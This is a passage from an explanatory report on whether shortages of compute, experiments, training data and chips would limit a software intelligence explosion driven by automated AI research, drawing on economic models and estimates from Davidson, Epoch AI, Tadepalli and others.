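Davidson has been told that estimates of ρ from the wider economy run from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100. He objects that the ratio of labour to capital usually varied by only about a factor of two in these studies. A software explosion would raise the ratio by several orders of magnitude, and nobody has tested the formula over that range.

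If labour doubles while compute stays fixed and α is 0.5, the formula implies that the pace rises by 41 per cent at ρ = 0 and by 40 per cent at ρ = −0.2. The pace has no ceiling in the first case and a ceiling of 32 times its starting level in the second, but data from such a narrow range could hardly distinguish the two. This is a good reason to distrust the low estimates of the ceiling, though it isn't evidence that the ceiling is high.

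Davidson also replies that substitution gets easier with time. Long-run estimates of ρ tend to be higher than short-run ones, and a ρ of 0 fits long-run economic growth well. He cites a hypothesis by Charles Jones that an influx of workers at first has too little equipment, but people later invent production methods that suit the new mix of workers and equipment. Millions of AI researchers might likewise find methods that need fewer experiments. Davidson expects this could take days or weeks rather than decades, since they would think quickly.

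The comparison is reasonable for the thinking part of the work. However, AI researchers would also have to find out whether their new methods worked, which could itself take experiments. How quickly they adjust therefore depends partly on the same scarce compute.

### Getting more from each experiment

Studies of factories measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems that do research could also become smarter and faster. Davidson reports a survey in which eight human AI researchers guessed how fast progress would be if everyone at an AI company were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median guess was six times as fast.

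In the formula, greater research ability cannot raise the ceiling if it only adds to labour. But more able researchers may also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and avoid subtle mistakes, which would have the same effect as adding compute (K). The ceiling is α^(1/ρ) × K, so it rises fivefold if researchers learn five times as much from each unit of compute.

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about how large these gains might be. The researchers imagined a company where 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced each employee, giving it 900 times as much research labour. In this scenario, compute for experiments kept growing at its usual rate, and the company had additional chips to run the copies.

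Most of the five researchers thought that the running time of experiments would be the main constraint. Their estimates of the overall speed-up ranged from about 2 to 20 times. With α at 0.5 and fixed compute, the formula gives a twofold speed-up for this much labour at ρ = −1 and a 20-fold speed-up at about ρ = −0.07. The researchers' guesses therefore cover nearly the whole range in dispute, although their compute was not fixed.

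They also disagreed about how much choosing better experiments would help. One thought that many people already choose well and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could do. Another suggested that a few experiments produce most of the value, so a company that ran more of the best ones could gain a lot. Several expected larger gains in small experiments, where writing the code often takes more effort than running it. Large runs offered less room for improvement because teams usually find the bugs at a smaller scale first.

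Some improvements need little experimental compute. One interviewee said that a shortage of skilled people, more than of chips, limits how many specialised models a company can fine-tune, and that abundant labour could also find better prompts and better software to run around a model. Davidson argues more generally that a developer may have several routes to better AI and needs only one that compute does not block, whereas the formula describes a process that stalls when either input runs short. Such routes could well extend a burst of progress, though perhaps not for long, given Ord's doubts about improvements that leave the underlying model unchanged.

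Davidson also finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 somewhat implausible, given everything that unlimited, extremely able researchers could do with today's chips. This is his main reason for putting ρ between −0.2 and 0. He bases this judgement on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could disagree.

He adds that within this range the choice of ρ matters little until research labour has grown more than about 1,000-fold. That seems to understate its effect, because at 1,000 times today's labour, the pace is 32 times today's if ρ is 0 but only 10 times if ρ is −0.2.

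### Whether experiments get cheaper

Davidson's most important reply is that a fixed supply of chips may not mean a fixed number of experiments. If better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. Eth and Davidson note that past algorithmic improvements have made experiments and training runs more efficient.

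If each doubling of efficiency doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments, Y also doubles, whatever the value of ρ. The ceiling then disappears, and progress accelerates if r is above 1, even when labour and experiments are poor substitutes.

Sceptics can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest training runs matter. Suppose a company has enough chips for 100 experiments, each using 1 per cent of the compute of its largest run. If efficiency doubles, the company can train a more capable model in a run of the same size, but it still has enough chips for only 100 such experiments. Whitfill and Wu make this explicit in their second version, where gains in efficiency cancel out.

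Experiments might have to grow in this way because some methods work only in large models. One of Forethought's interviewees gave the example of training on human feedback, which works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve the much smaller GPT-1 or GPT-2. A company that had tested the method only on small models might have abandoned it. As the largest models grow, experiments that were once large enough may no longer show which methods work in them.

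The first of Davidson's two answers is that researchers may learn to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. Whitfill and Wu's model includes a factor for this, which equals 1,000 if an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is as informative as a full-sized one. A constant factor doesn't affect whether growth is explosive, but if AI researchers keep raising it, they can run more and more useful experiments without new chips. Chan and colleagues note that some extrapolation from very small scales is already possible and that more research could plausibly improve it.

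His second answer is that algorithmic progress did not slow down over the past decade, even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs. Those runs grew much faster than the world's stock of AI chips. If experiments of that size were the constraint, progress should have slowed.

This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but weak evidence about what would happen with a fixed supply of chips. The number of researchers and the total compute for experiments both grew quickly during that decade, and either could have made up for the lack of very large experiments. Global figures may also be misleading, because the leading companies increased their spending on experiments as their models grew.

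A company could also pause work on making its largest model more capable and use each gain in efficiency to train a model of the same ability with less compute. Experiments of nearly full size would then need less compute too. This would give the company more AI researchers rather than better ones. The feedback loop could continue this way until researchers ran out of ways to save compute, and the company could then use everything it had learned in one large training run.

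Davidson estimates a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone will increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold within a year, despite the shortage of chips. A ρ of −0.2 would make this very difficult, because the burst would end after a 32-fold gain if λ and β were 1 and the supply of useful experiments stayed fixed. A 100,000-fold gain therefore requires a ρ much closer to 0, ideas that stay fairly easy to find, or experiments that keep needing less compute or becoming more informative.

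### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and existing data, and that new experiments would now be more useful. One proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how the budget affects the improvements they find. Random allocation matters because companies normally give the most chips to their most promising projects, which makes compute look more useful than it is.

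Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomise both labour and compute across teams. This would be expensive, so they propose using AI labour as a stand-in for human labour. A company could also ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both, which would cost even less.

The answers would show which input managers find scarcer, but probably not whether there is a ceiling. If σ is 1, the gain from doubling both inputs equals the product of the gains from doubling each separately. If σ is below 1, the gain from doubling both is larger than that product. With α at 0.5 and ρ at −0.2, doubling either input alone multiplies progress by 1.40. The product of the two gains is then 1.95, while doubling both inputs multiplies progress by 2, and no manager could estimate progress precisely enough to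 detect that difference.

A useful test would need much more extreme ratios of labour to compute, which AI labour makes possible. Suppose a company gives some teams a tenth of their usual compute and ten times their usual labour. With α at 0.5, these teams would work at their normal pace if ρ is 0, at 60 per cent of it if ρ is −0.2, and at 20 per cent if ρ is −1. The company would have to try several ratios, because a slowdown at a single ratio could also come from a higher α.

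Such a trial could still give the wrong answer if it counted improvements that work only in small models. Ho and Whitfill also propose testing how well algorithms developed in small training runs carry over to large ones. If most carry over, compute is less of a constraint than sceptics think. But checking this for the largest models requires a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.

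## Do better algorithms need larger training runs?

Even a company that could recognise good ideas without testing them might run short of compute, because some ideas help far more in a large training run than in a small one. If most past progress came from such ideas, part of the gain that researchers credit to better algorithms was due to larger training runs, and that part would fade once the runs stopped growing.

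### Measuring what compute does not explain

Researchers measure algorithmic progress indirectly. They estimate how much the growth in training compute should have improved AI, and credit the rest of the improvement to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this to how economists measure productivity growth, as the part of output growth that labour and capital do not account for. The usual formula is C = A × T, where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Anything that improves a model without adding compute, including better data, counts towards A.

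*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, so efficiency grew almost threefold a year. The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months. The estimate covers only pre-training.

Later estimates include at least some post-training, and most are higher. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker of 3.5 times a year for the whole process. Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, put the figure at about ten times a year in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the research institute MIRI, estimates 16 to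 60 times a year for models from 2023 to 2025, depending on how the results are averaged. It measures how quickly developers reach a level that someone else has already reached, which is easier than reaching it first, partly because they can train on the older model's outputs.

The data behind all these figures are thin. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply a 240-million-fold gain in training efficiency over a full year. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Ho reports Parker Whitfill's argument that, because of this assumption, the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower than the estimate.

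The estimate of r, the return to research, depends on which figure is used. A tenfold gain is roughly two triplings, so if efficiency grows tenfold a year rather than threefold, the same growth in research effort implies an r about twice as high.

Ho finds the higher figure puzzling, however. It would imply a gain of nearly a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, yet the two models' algorithms do not look very different. He suggests that a few algorithms became more valuable as training runs grew, that the data improved, or both.

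### Gains that grow with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the gains by experiment. They started with a small transformer, the network design behind today's language models, with 3.6 million parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). They replaced one modern component at a time with an older one and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well.

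| Improvement | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each main step of the network instead of after it | 1.87 times |
| A newer method of adjusting the parameters (AdamW) | 1.67 times |
| A newer way of representing word order | 1.44 times |
| A newer activation function, which shapes the signals inside the network | 1.17 times |
| Newer schedules for the size of each adjustment | Less than 1.05 times |

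These gains overlap. Multiplying the separate estimates for four changes gave 3.55, but reversing all four together reduced training efficiency by a factor of only 1.33. Moving from an LSTM, the older design that the researchers used as their 2012 starting point, to a modern transformer made training 7.9 times as efficient. Gundlach and colleagues then included published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. This brought the total gain to about 76-fold, while the 2024 study implied 22,000-fold for the same period.

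To find the rest, they trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters. The transformer improved faster as compute grew. Their fitted curves imply that each tenfold increase in training compute multiplies its advantage by about 2.4.

Gundlach and colleagues found a second gain of this kind in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. The 2022 Chinchilla rule uses a smaller model and more text than an earlier rule from 2020. They calculated from published formulas that its benefit grows with compute at large scales. The other changes they tested gave small gains that stayed about the same at every size.

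The total gain is 3,360-fold when extrapolated to a typical leading training run of 2023, which used 1.3 × 10^22 arithmetic operations. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule account for 88 per cent of that gain on a logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as progress of 1.5 times a year at small scale and 2.5 times a year at the largest. In the latest version of the paper, the figure for the largest scale is 2.1.

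The rate also depends on which older algorithm serves as the baseline. In a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers, efficiency rises by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary transformers of the same size. Measured efficiency could therefore keep rising rapidly even if researchers discovered nothing new.

The extrapolation is long, since the largest LSTM experiments used about a hundred-thousandth of the compute of a leading 2023 run. If the difference between the two slopes were 25 per cent smaller or larger, the total could range from 485-fold to about 36,000-fold. Better tuning might also have helped the LSTMs at larger sizes.

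But the study could also understate the role of scale, because it treats the gain from mixture-of-experts models as a fixed factor of two. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies in which this gain grew with compute. One found a sevenfold gain at 10^22 operations, and the other found a 20-fold gain at 10^20. Forethought suspects that training on problems with checkable answers depends on scale too, because a model has to solve some of the problems before training can reinforce its successes. Nobody has measured this well. The evidence that scale matters is therefore fairly good for pre-training, though the size of the effect is uncertain, and much weaker for the methods behind recent progress.

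### If training runs stopped growing

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with a deliberately extreme formula:

C = min(A, T) × T

Better algorithms help only while A is below T. Suppose that T stays at 100 while A starts at 10 and triples every year.

| Year | A | Capability if C = A × T | Capability if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
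| 2 | 90 | 9,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | 270 | 27,000 | 10,000 |
| 4 | 810 | 81,000 | 10,000 |

In the extreme version, capability stops growing at T², however good the algorithms become. If the company then obtained ten times the compute, capability would jump 81-fold, because the company could use the algorithms it had accumulated. In the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, the response of capability to efficiency (c) drops from 1 to 0 once A passes T, and the feedback loop stops.

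Even a partial dependence on larger training runs would matter. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast with constant training compute, which would halve r. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would then fall to between 0.6 and 0.95, below the threshold. Forethought, which generally takes a software intelligence explosion seriously, accepts that this could very plausibly block one.

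If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the two corrections would roughly cancel out. After considering both, Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than before, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance of a 100,000-fold software gain within a year.

Cunningham and colleagues also reply that researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because compute was growing. Researchers had little reason to look for algorithms that nobody could afford to run, and no way to test them. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might look for methods that make better use of the training runs they had, as university groups already do to some extent.

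This is plausible, but the evidence so far supports it only modestly. Many researchers have long had to work with small budgets, yet efficiency at small scale grew by only about 1.5 times a year. However, these groups had far less labour than a fully automated company would have, and the best-funded researchers had strong reasons to concentrate on large models.

Scale-dependence lowers the estimate of past progress on fixed compute, but it may also make the past a poor guide to what AI researchers would find. A software intelligence explosion would start from much larger training runs than the ones Gundlach and colleagues studied. Forethought suggests that each increase in compute makes a new set of algorithms worth finding, so an automated company with a fixed but very large supply of chips might have many left to discover.

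### Finding old advances with little compute

An algorithm that needs a large training run to deliver its full benefit may still show some benefit in a small one. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest article for Epoch AI, Josephson (2025) asked whether researchers could have made past advances without much compute. Josephson's team at the University of Chicago reviewed several families of language models and divided their improvements into those that help at any size and those that help only with a lot of compute.

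The team then tested several improvements on a reduced version of GPT-2 with 165 million parameters. Three that help at any size together made training about 3.5 times as efficient. For the transformer, the team relied on published estimates of a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. Josephson concludes that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain, and that developers needed large amounts of compute to find and confirm them.

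The second part of this conclusion is doubtful for the transformer, the most important case. Gundlach and colleagues found that a modern transformer was already about eight times as efficient as an LSTM in tiny training runs, and that its lead grew as the runs got larger. Their final experiments took three days on eight older-generation graphics chips. A small laboratory could therefore have recognised the transformer's promise, although most of the benefit appears only in large training runs.

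Gundlach and colleagues already knew which designs to compare and how to train them, which the field had taken years to learn. They also warn that some algorithms might make small models worse but large ones better.

DeepSeek used better algorithms to make up for limited hardware. Josephson reports that the final training run for DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1. But Josephson points out that the most important of these algorithms work best at large scale. A shortage of chips can evidently push researchers towards more efficient methods without removing the need for large training runs.

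### Better data as a rival explanation

Much of the measured progress may have come from better training data rather than new algorithms or larger training runs. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that developers have replaced unfiltered web pages with data closely matched to the tasks they want models to do. The main example is Qwen3, which has nearly the same design and training method as the older Llama 2 but gets much better results. Qwen3's training data included large amounts of artificially generated mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

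Millidge wrote mainly from experience and proposed testing old and new model designs on old and new data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, ran this kind of test with public models and data sets from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better model designs and training methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the two separate gains would give 44-fold, so they overlap considerably when measured as savings in compute.

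The result may not hold for the largest models. Small models have little capacity to waste on poor text, while Patel and Han think large ones may do better with more text, even if its average quality is lower. Forethought cites a study that found the benefit of filtering data shrinks with scale and eventually reverses. Patel and Han add that many improvements in model design help mainly by keeping large training runs from failing, a benefit that would not show up in measurements of efficiency in small runs.

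Still, Ho noted in early 2026 that AI had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data could explain that progress. If it does, a company with a fixed stock of chips could keep improving its models as long as it could keep improving its data.

### Whether AI can make its own training data

Much of the past improvement in data came from better selection. Patel and Han point out that most of the data sets they tested are subsets of the same collection of web pages, and the gains from choosing among those pages are limited. Developers have since turned to human experts, who write demonstrations and build simulated tasks for models to practise on.

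Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argues that a data bottleneck will slow an intelligence explosion (*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, from the AI news site Transformer). AI research involves many skills that people learn through experience and never write down, such as judging which experiments are worthwhile or running huge computing clusters. Recording experts at work would take months, and Reed expects the first attempts to fail. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for AI developers, says that a shortage of experts already limits the work.

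Once AI is better than any human expert, developers can no longer collect better examples from people, so AI systems have to produce them. Forethought adds that today's models understand current techniques partly because people have written so much about them. An AI system that invented a replacement for the transformer would have no such writing to learn from, and might be worse at working with its own invention than with the older design.

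AI can already make some of its own training data. It can generate mathematical problems and keep only those whose answers pass a check. It can also practise in simulated environments, as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it mastered chess in four hours. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, notes that automated researchers could test many improvements to training data just by training models on different versions of it and comparing the results.

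Davidson also expects AI researchers to find algorithms that need far less data. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, so such learning is clearly possible. Reed doubts that automated researchers would be good at finding such new approaches. They disagree mostly about whether this will take months or years.

Forethought concludes that a lack of data would slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three successive improvements would take six, five and four months without extra work on data. If that work makes each take 50 per cent longer, they take nine, seven and a half, and six months, so each is still faster than the last. The argument assumes that this percentage stays about the same. If good data became harder to make with every advance, the improvements could stop getting faster.

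Making training data also takes compute. Transformer cites guesses that AI companies already spend around 20 per cent of their compute on this. To produce examples better than any human's, AI systems may have to think for a long time about each one. With a fixed stock of chips, that would leave less compute for research and experiments.

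## How many AI researchers can the existing chips run?

AI researchers run on the same chips as their experiments, although the formula for substitution between labour and compute treats the two as separate inputs. The chips are also needed to make training data, train the next model and serve customers. Revenue from customers pays for the other uses, and OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity, so each chip it moves to research probably reduces its sales.

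A company can use the chips it has set aside for AI researchers to run many agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision), run fewer agents on a stronger model, or let each agent think for longer. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), which announced three models, includes prices and test scores that give a rough idea of the trade-offs. The strongest model, Sol, costs $30 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of a word. Terra costs half as much and Luna a fifth. On OpenAI's own index of AI research tasks, Sol scored 57.9, Terra 56.3 and Luna 41.9. If prices reflect the compute each model uses, OpenAI could run two copies of Terra or five of Luna with the compute needed for one copy of Sol. Each copy of Terra would be nearly as good a researcher as Sol, but each copy of Luna would be much weaker.

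Sol also has a "max" setting, which lets it reason for longer, and an "ultra" setting, which splits a task among four agents. With four agents, it scored 91.9 per cent on a test of command-line work, up from 88.8 per cent, and produced results sooner, but it used more tokens.

### How companies divide their compute

Companies publish little about how they divide their computing budgets. In 2025, Josh You estimated for Epoch AI that final training runs took about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. The estimate starts from press reports of documents for investors, which implied about $5 billion for research and training and $1.8 billion for serving customers. The documents dated from September 2024, so part of that spending was a projection. Epoch AI then estimated the cost of training each released model. At the middle of its ranges for the number of chips, the length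 of the run and the rental price, GPT-4.5 accounted for about $390 million of a total of roughly $500 million.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) makes similar estimates for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share for final training runs |
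|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6 per cent |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6 per cent |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3 per cent |

MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that a company behind the leaders can copy what works and skip many experiments. But Z.ai is also behind the leaders, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu attribute about 40 per cent of MiniMax's training cost to one video model, and without that model's family MiniMax's share would be about 12 per cent. The table also shows shares of spending, not of calculations. Experiments often leave chips idle, for example while someone looks for a bug, so final training runs probably account for more of the calculations than of the spending.

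OpenAI has since shifted its compute towards customers. Research and training took nearly three-quarters of its compute spending in 2024 but only about half of its compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI reports that research spending was nonetheless projected to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion.

The share of compute used to run AI researchers is the least known. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that internal coding inference, the compute that runs coding agents for its own staff, had grown 100-fold as a share of research compute in six months. It did not publish the share itself, which must have started at 1 per cent or less because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. The share could have risen from 0.05 to 5 per cent, for example, or from 0.5 to 50 per cent. It has probably grown since then, given the trend Emberson describes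 in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

In 2025, the *Compute Forecast* for AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, projected that a leading company would eventually use only 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run AI researchers. Another 35 per cent would go to experiments and 20 per cent to generating training data.

Companies can quickly change how they divide their chips. In August 2026, new security rules restricted work on one class of OpenAI's models. Within a week, the company had cut the chips for that class by 59 per cent in the training work it analysed, and increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the cut, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). A company that found its AI researchers had become more useful could presumably give them more chips just as quickly.

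### A worked estimate

Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s, a common type of Nvidia AI chip, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. If half of these chips are for research, as in 2025, and we assume that a tenth of the research chips run AI researchers, that makes 87,000 chips for AI researchers.

Suppose also that each chip generates 100 tokens a second and that an AI researcher needs 3 million tokens for an eight-hour working day. The 87,000 chips then generate 8.7 million tokens a second, or about 750 billion a day, which is enough for 250,000 working days of research. Since the chips can run around the clock, and 24 hours is three working days, about 84,000 AI researchers could run at any one time.

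A calculation from prices gives a much lower number. In August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of agent work a day at public prices, and the top tenth each used more than $7,000, so the average was at least $940. OpenAI also reports that its research staff got 3.1 working days from agents for each working day of their own. If these figures cover the same people, an agent's working day costs at least $300. If half of this pays for compute, in line with the profit margin Epoch AI thought plausible for 2024, and a chip rents for $2 an hour, each working day takes 75 chip-hours. The 87,000 chips can then run only about 9,300 AI researchers at once.

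The two results differ by a factor of nine. The token calculation leaves out the compute agents use to read large amounts of code and many experiment logs. The price calculation may give too few researchers, because the true profit margin could be higher than half. The table shows both estimates for different shares of the research chips.

| Share of research chips running AI researchers | From tokens | From prices | From tokens, at a tenth of the cost | From prices, at a tenth of the cost |
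|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 8,400 | 930 | 84,000 | 9,300 |
| 10 per cent | 84,000 | 9,300 | 840,000 | 93,000 |
| 50 per cent | 420,000 | 46,000 | 4.2 million | 460,000 |

A tenfold fall in the compute needed for inference would let the company run ten times as many AI researchers, but would add few chips for their experiments. If the company keeps the same number of researchers, it frees about 78,000 chips, which adds only 10 per cent to the 783,000 it already has for experiments, training and data. If it runs ten times as many researchers instead, the number of those 783,000 chips per researcher falls from about nine to less than one on the token estimate, and from 84 to eight on the price estimate. A shortage of experiments could then limit the pace of research.

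*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws on an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues for models whose weights anyone can download. They estimate that better algorithms reduced the cost of reaching a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science by a factor of 3.2 a year. At that rate, the cost would fall tenfold in about two years, but the 90 per cent interval runs from a little over one year to more than five.

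Market prices for a fixed level of performance have fallen much faster, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year. But part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware and changes in pricing, and part from small models that developers train for longer or on the outputs of larger ones. Tadepalli cites an estimate that cutting the compute needed to run a model about tenfold in this way takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. On a fixed stock of chips, some of the compute that appears to be saved in running models is therefore used to train them instead.

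### Why more copies are not better researchers

AI researchers who think ten times as fast are more useful than ten times as many researchers. Copies can divide up independent jobs, such as testing a hundred different settings, but not a chain of reasoning in which each step depends on the one before. Running 900 copies at human speed supplies the same total labour as the 30 copies at 30 times human speed in Forethought's interviews, but the 900 would still need a month for a chain of reasoning that takes a person a month. However, running copies faster tends to reduce a chip's total output, because a chip generates the most tokens when it handles many requests at once, which slows each answer.

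Many mediocre researchers can't necessarily do the work of a good one. If an agent solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts, ten independent attempts have a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. If it succeeds in only 0.1 per cent, ten attempts raise the chance to 1 per cent. Copies of the same model are also likely to repeat each other's mistakes, which makes extra attempts less useful than this arithmetic suggests. Someone also has to recognise the right answer, which in AI research often takes an experiment.

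Tadepalli objects to Jones's equation on these grounds. If research effort is a single quantity, enough first-year computer science students could together do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

### Cheaper AI labour and more capable AI labour

Tadepalli's own model separates two kinds of progress. Efficiency is how much work AI does per unit of compute on the research tasks it can already do. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do, and people have to do the rest. The tasks complement one another, so too little work on some holds back research as a whole.

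Research effort in this model has two limits. It cannot exceed the sum of human and AI labour, with both measured in human researchers. It also cannot exceed

L ÷ (1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is human labour, s is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Nobody has estimated this σ for AI research, so Tadepalli takes a value of 0.61 from Epoch AI's model of AI automation in the wider economy. With that value, the model gives the following research effort, as a multiple of what the human staff could do alone.

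| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| 90 per cent | 11 | 68 | 207 | 367 |
| 99 per cent | 11 | 101 | 959 | 134,000 |

Cheaper AI labour moves a company to the right in this table, and more capable AI labour moves it down. If AI can do only half the tasks, increasing AI labour from 10 to 1,000 times the human staff raises research effort by just over a third, because the work still has to wait for people to do the other half. If AI labour stays at ten times the human staff, raising the share of tasks it can do from 90 to 99 per cent adds almost nothing to research effort, because the same chips have to cover more tasks.

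In this model, a software intelligence explosion occurs only if both kinds of progress outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Tadepalli therefore calculates a separate return for each, and both returns must exceed 1.

An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its time horizon and none longer, which leaves the longest tasks to people. Using 96 tasks for which METR has measured human completion times, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. If people do half the work now, they would do 20 per cent after one doubling and 8 per cent after two, but their share would never reach zero.

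This estimate relies heavily on the 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, none of which took more than 18.5 hours. When Tadepalli includes all tasks longer than an hour, the share automated by each doubling drops from 60 to 30 per cent. Length may also be a poor guide to what AI can do. People at OpenAI still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue, and some of those decisions may take only minutes. METR's tasks have a clear scope and automatic scoring, so they require little such judgement.

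Tadepalli compares progress in efficiency and capability with the growth of research staff at leading AI companies, which is about 2.4-fold a year. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, for a return of 1.07. The return for capability is 3.45, based on METR's time horizon doubling every 131 days since 2023, with 46 per cent of that growth credited to software. Both returns are very uncertain, with 95 per cent intervals of 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability.

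In 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both returns exceed 1. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations, which makes it the more likely constraint. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency is growing would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

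The efficiency figure combines four estimates, with half the weight on Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 3.2-fold a year for running models. That estimate alone would give a return of 1.36. The lowest estimate, which counts only the improvements in training that do not depend on scale, would give about 0.1. If research effort includes compute for experiments, Tadepalli's figures imply that effort has grown about 3.2-fold a year, and the return to efficiency falls to 0.8.

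The model uses compute only to run AI researchers. Tadepalli leaves out the chips needed for experiments and training, whose shortage is what sceptics worry about most, so the model is too favourable to an intelligence explosion. Two other simplifications bias it against one. The model treats outstanding work as equivalent to a larger amount of adequate work, so an AI system with better research judgement than any person counts only as cheaper labour. It also rules out full automation, which would remove the limit set by human labour.

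Tadepalli also keeps the number of chips that run AI researchers fixed, but a company could reassign chips from other work. In the worked example, raising the AI researchers' share of research chips from 10 to 50 per cent would give the company five times as many AI researchers. But it could make a shift like this only once or twice before running out of chips to reassign, and each time it would have fewer left to test the researchers' proposals.

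## How fast can the supply of chips, electricity and money grow?

A company can expand its AI workforce a few times over by reassigning existing chips. After that, it needs new chips, power to run them and money to pay for both. If supply keeps growing at its recent pace, a shortage of compute may never hold research back for long, but software progress could slow if that growth slows.

### Growth to date

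In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated from chip sales that the world's AI computing capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90 per cent interval from 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI Compute Capacity Doubles Every Seven Months*, 2026). The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* adds that the chips providing this capacity needed more than 10 gigawatts of power, about twice what New York City uses.

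The average includes a surge in 2023, when sales of new capacity grew about sixfold. Since 2024, the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, total capacity will eventually grow at that rate too.

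Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest annual growth in total capacity at 2.6-fold. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year. A company that buys new chips may therefore expand its AI workforce faster than its capacity for experiments.

The compute used in the largest training runs has grown faster than the stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite growth of four to five times a year since 2010, but warn that data on these runs have been scarce since 2024. For leading language models, Epoch AI estimates about fivefold growth a year since 2020. The largest run it knows of is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. GPT-5 came later and used about a fifth of that, so leading models may already have fallen behind the trend.

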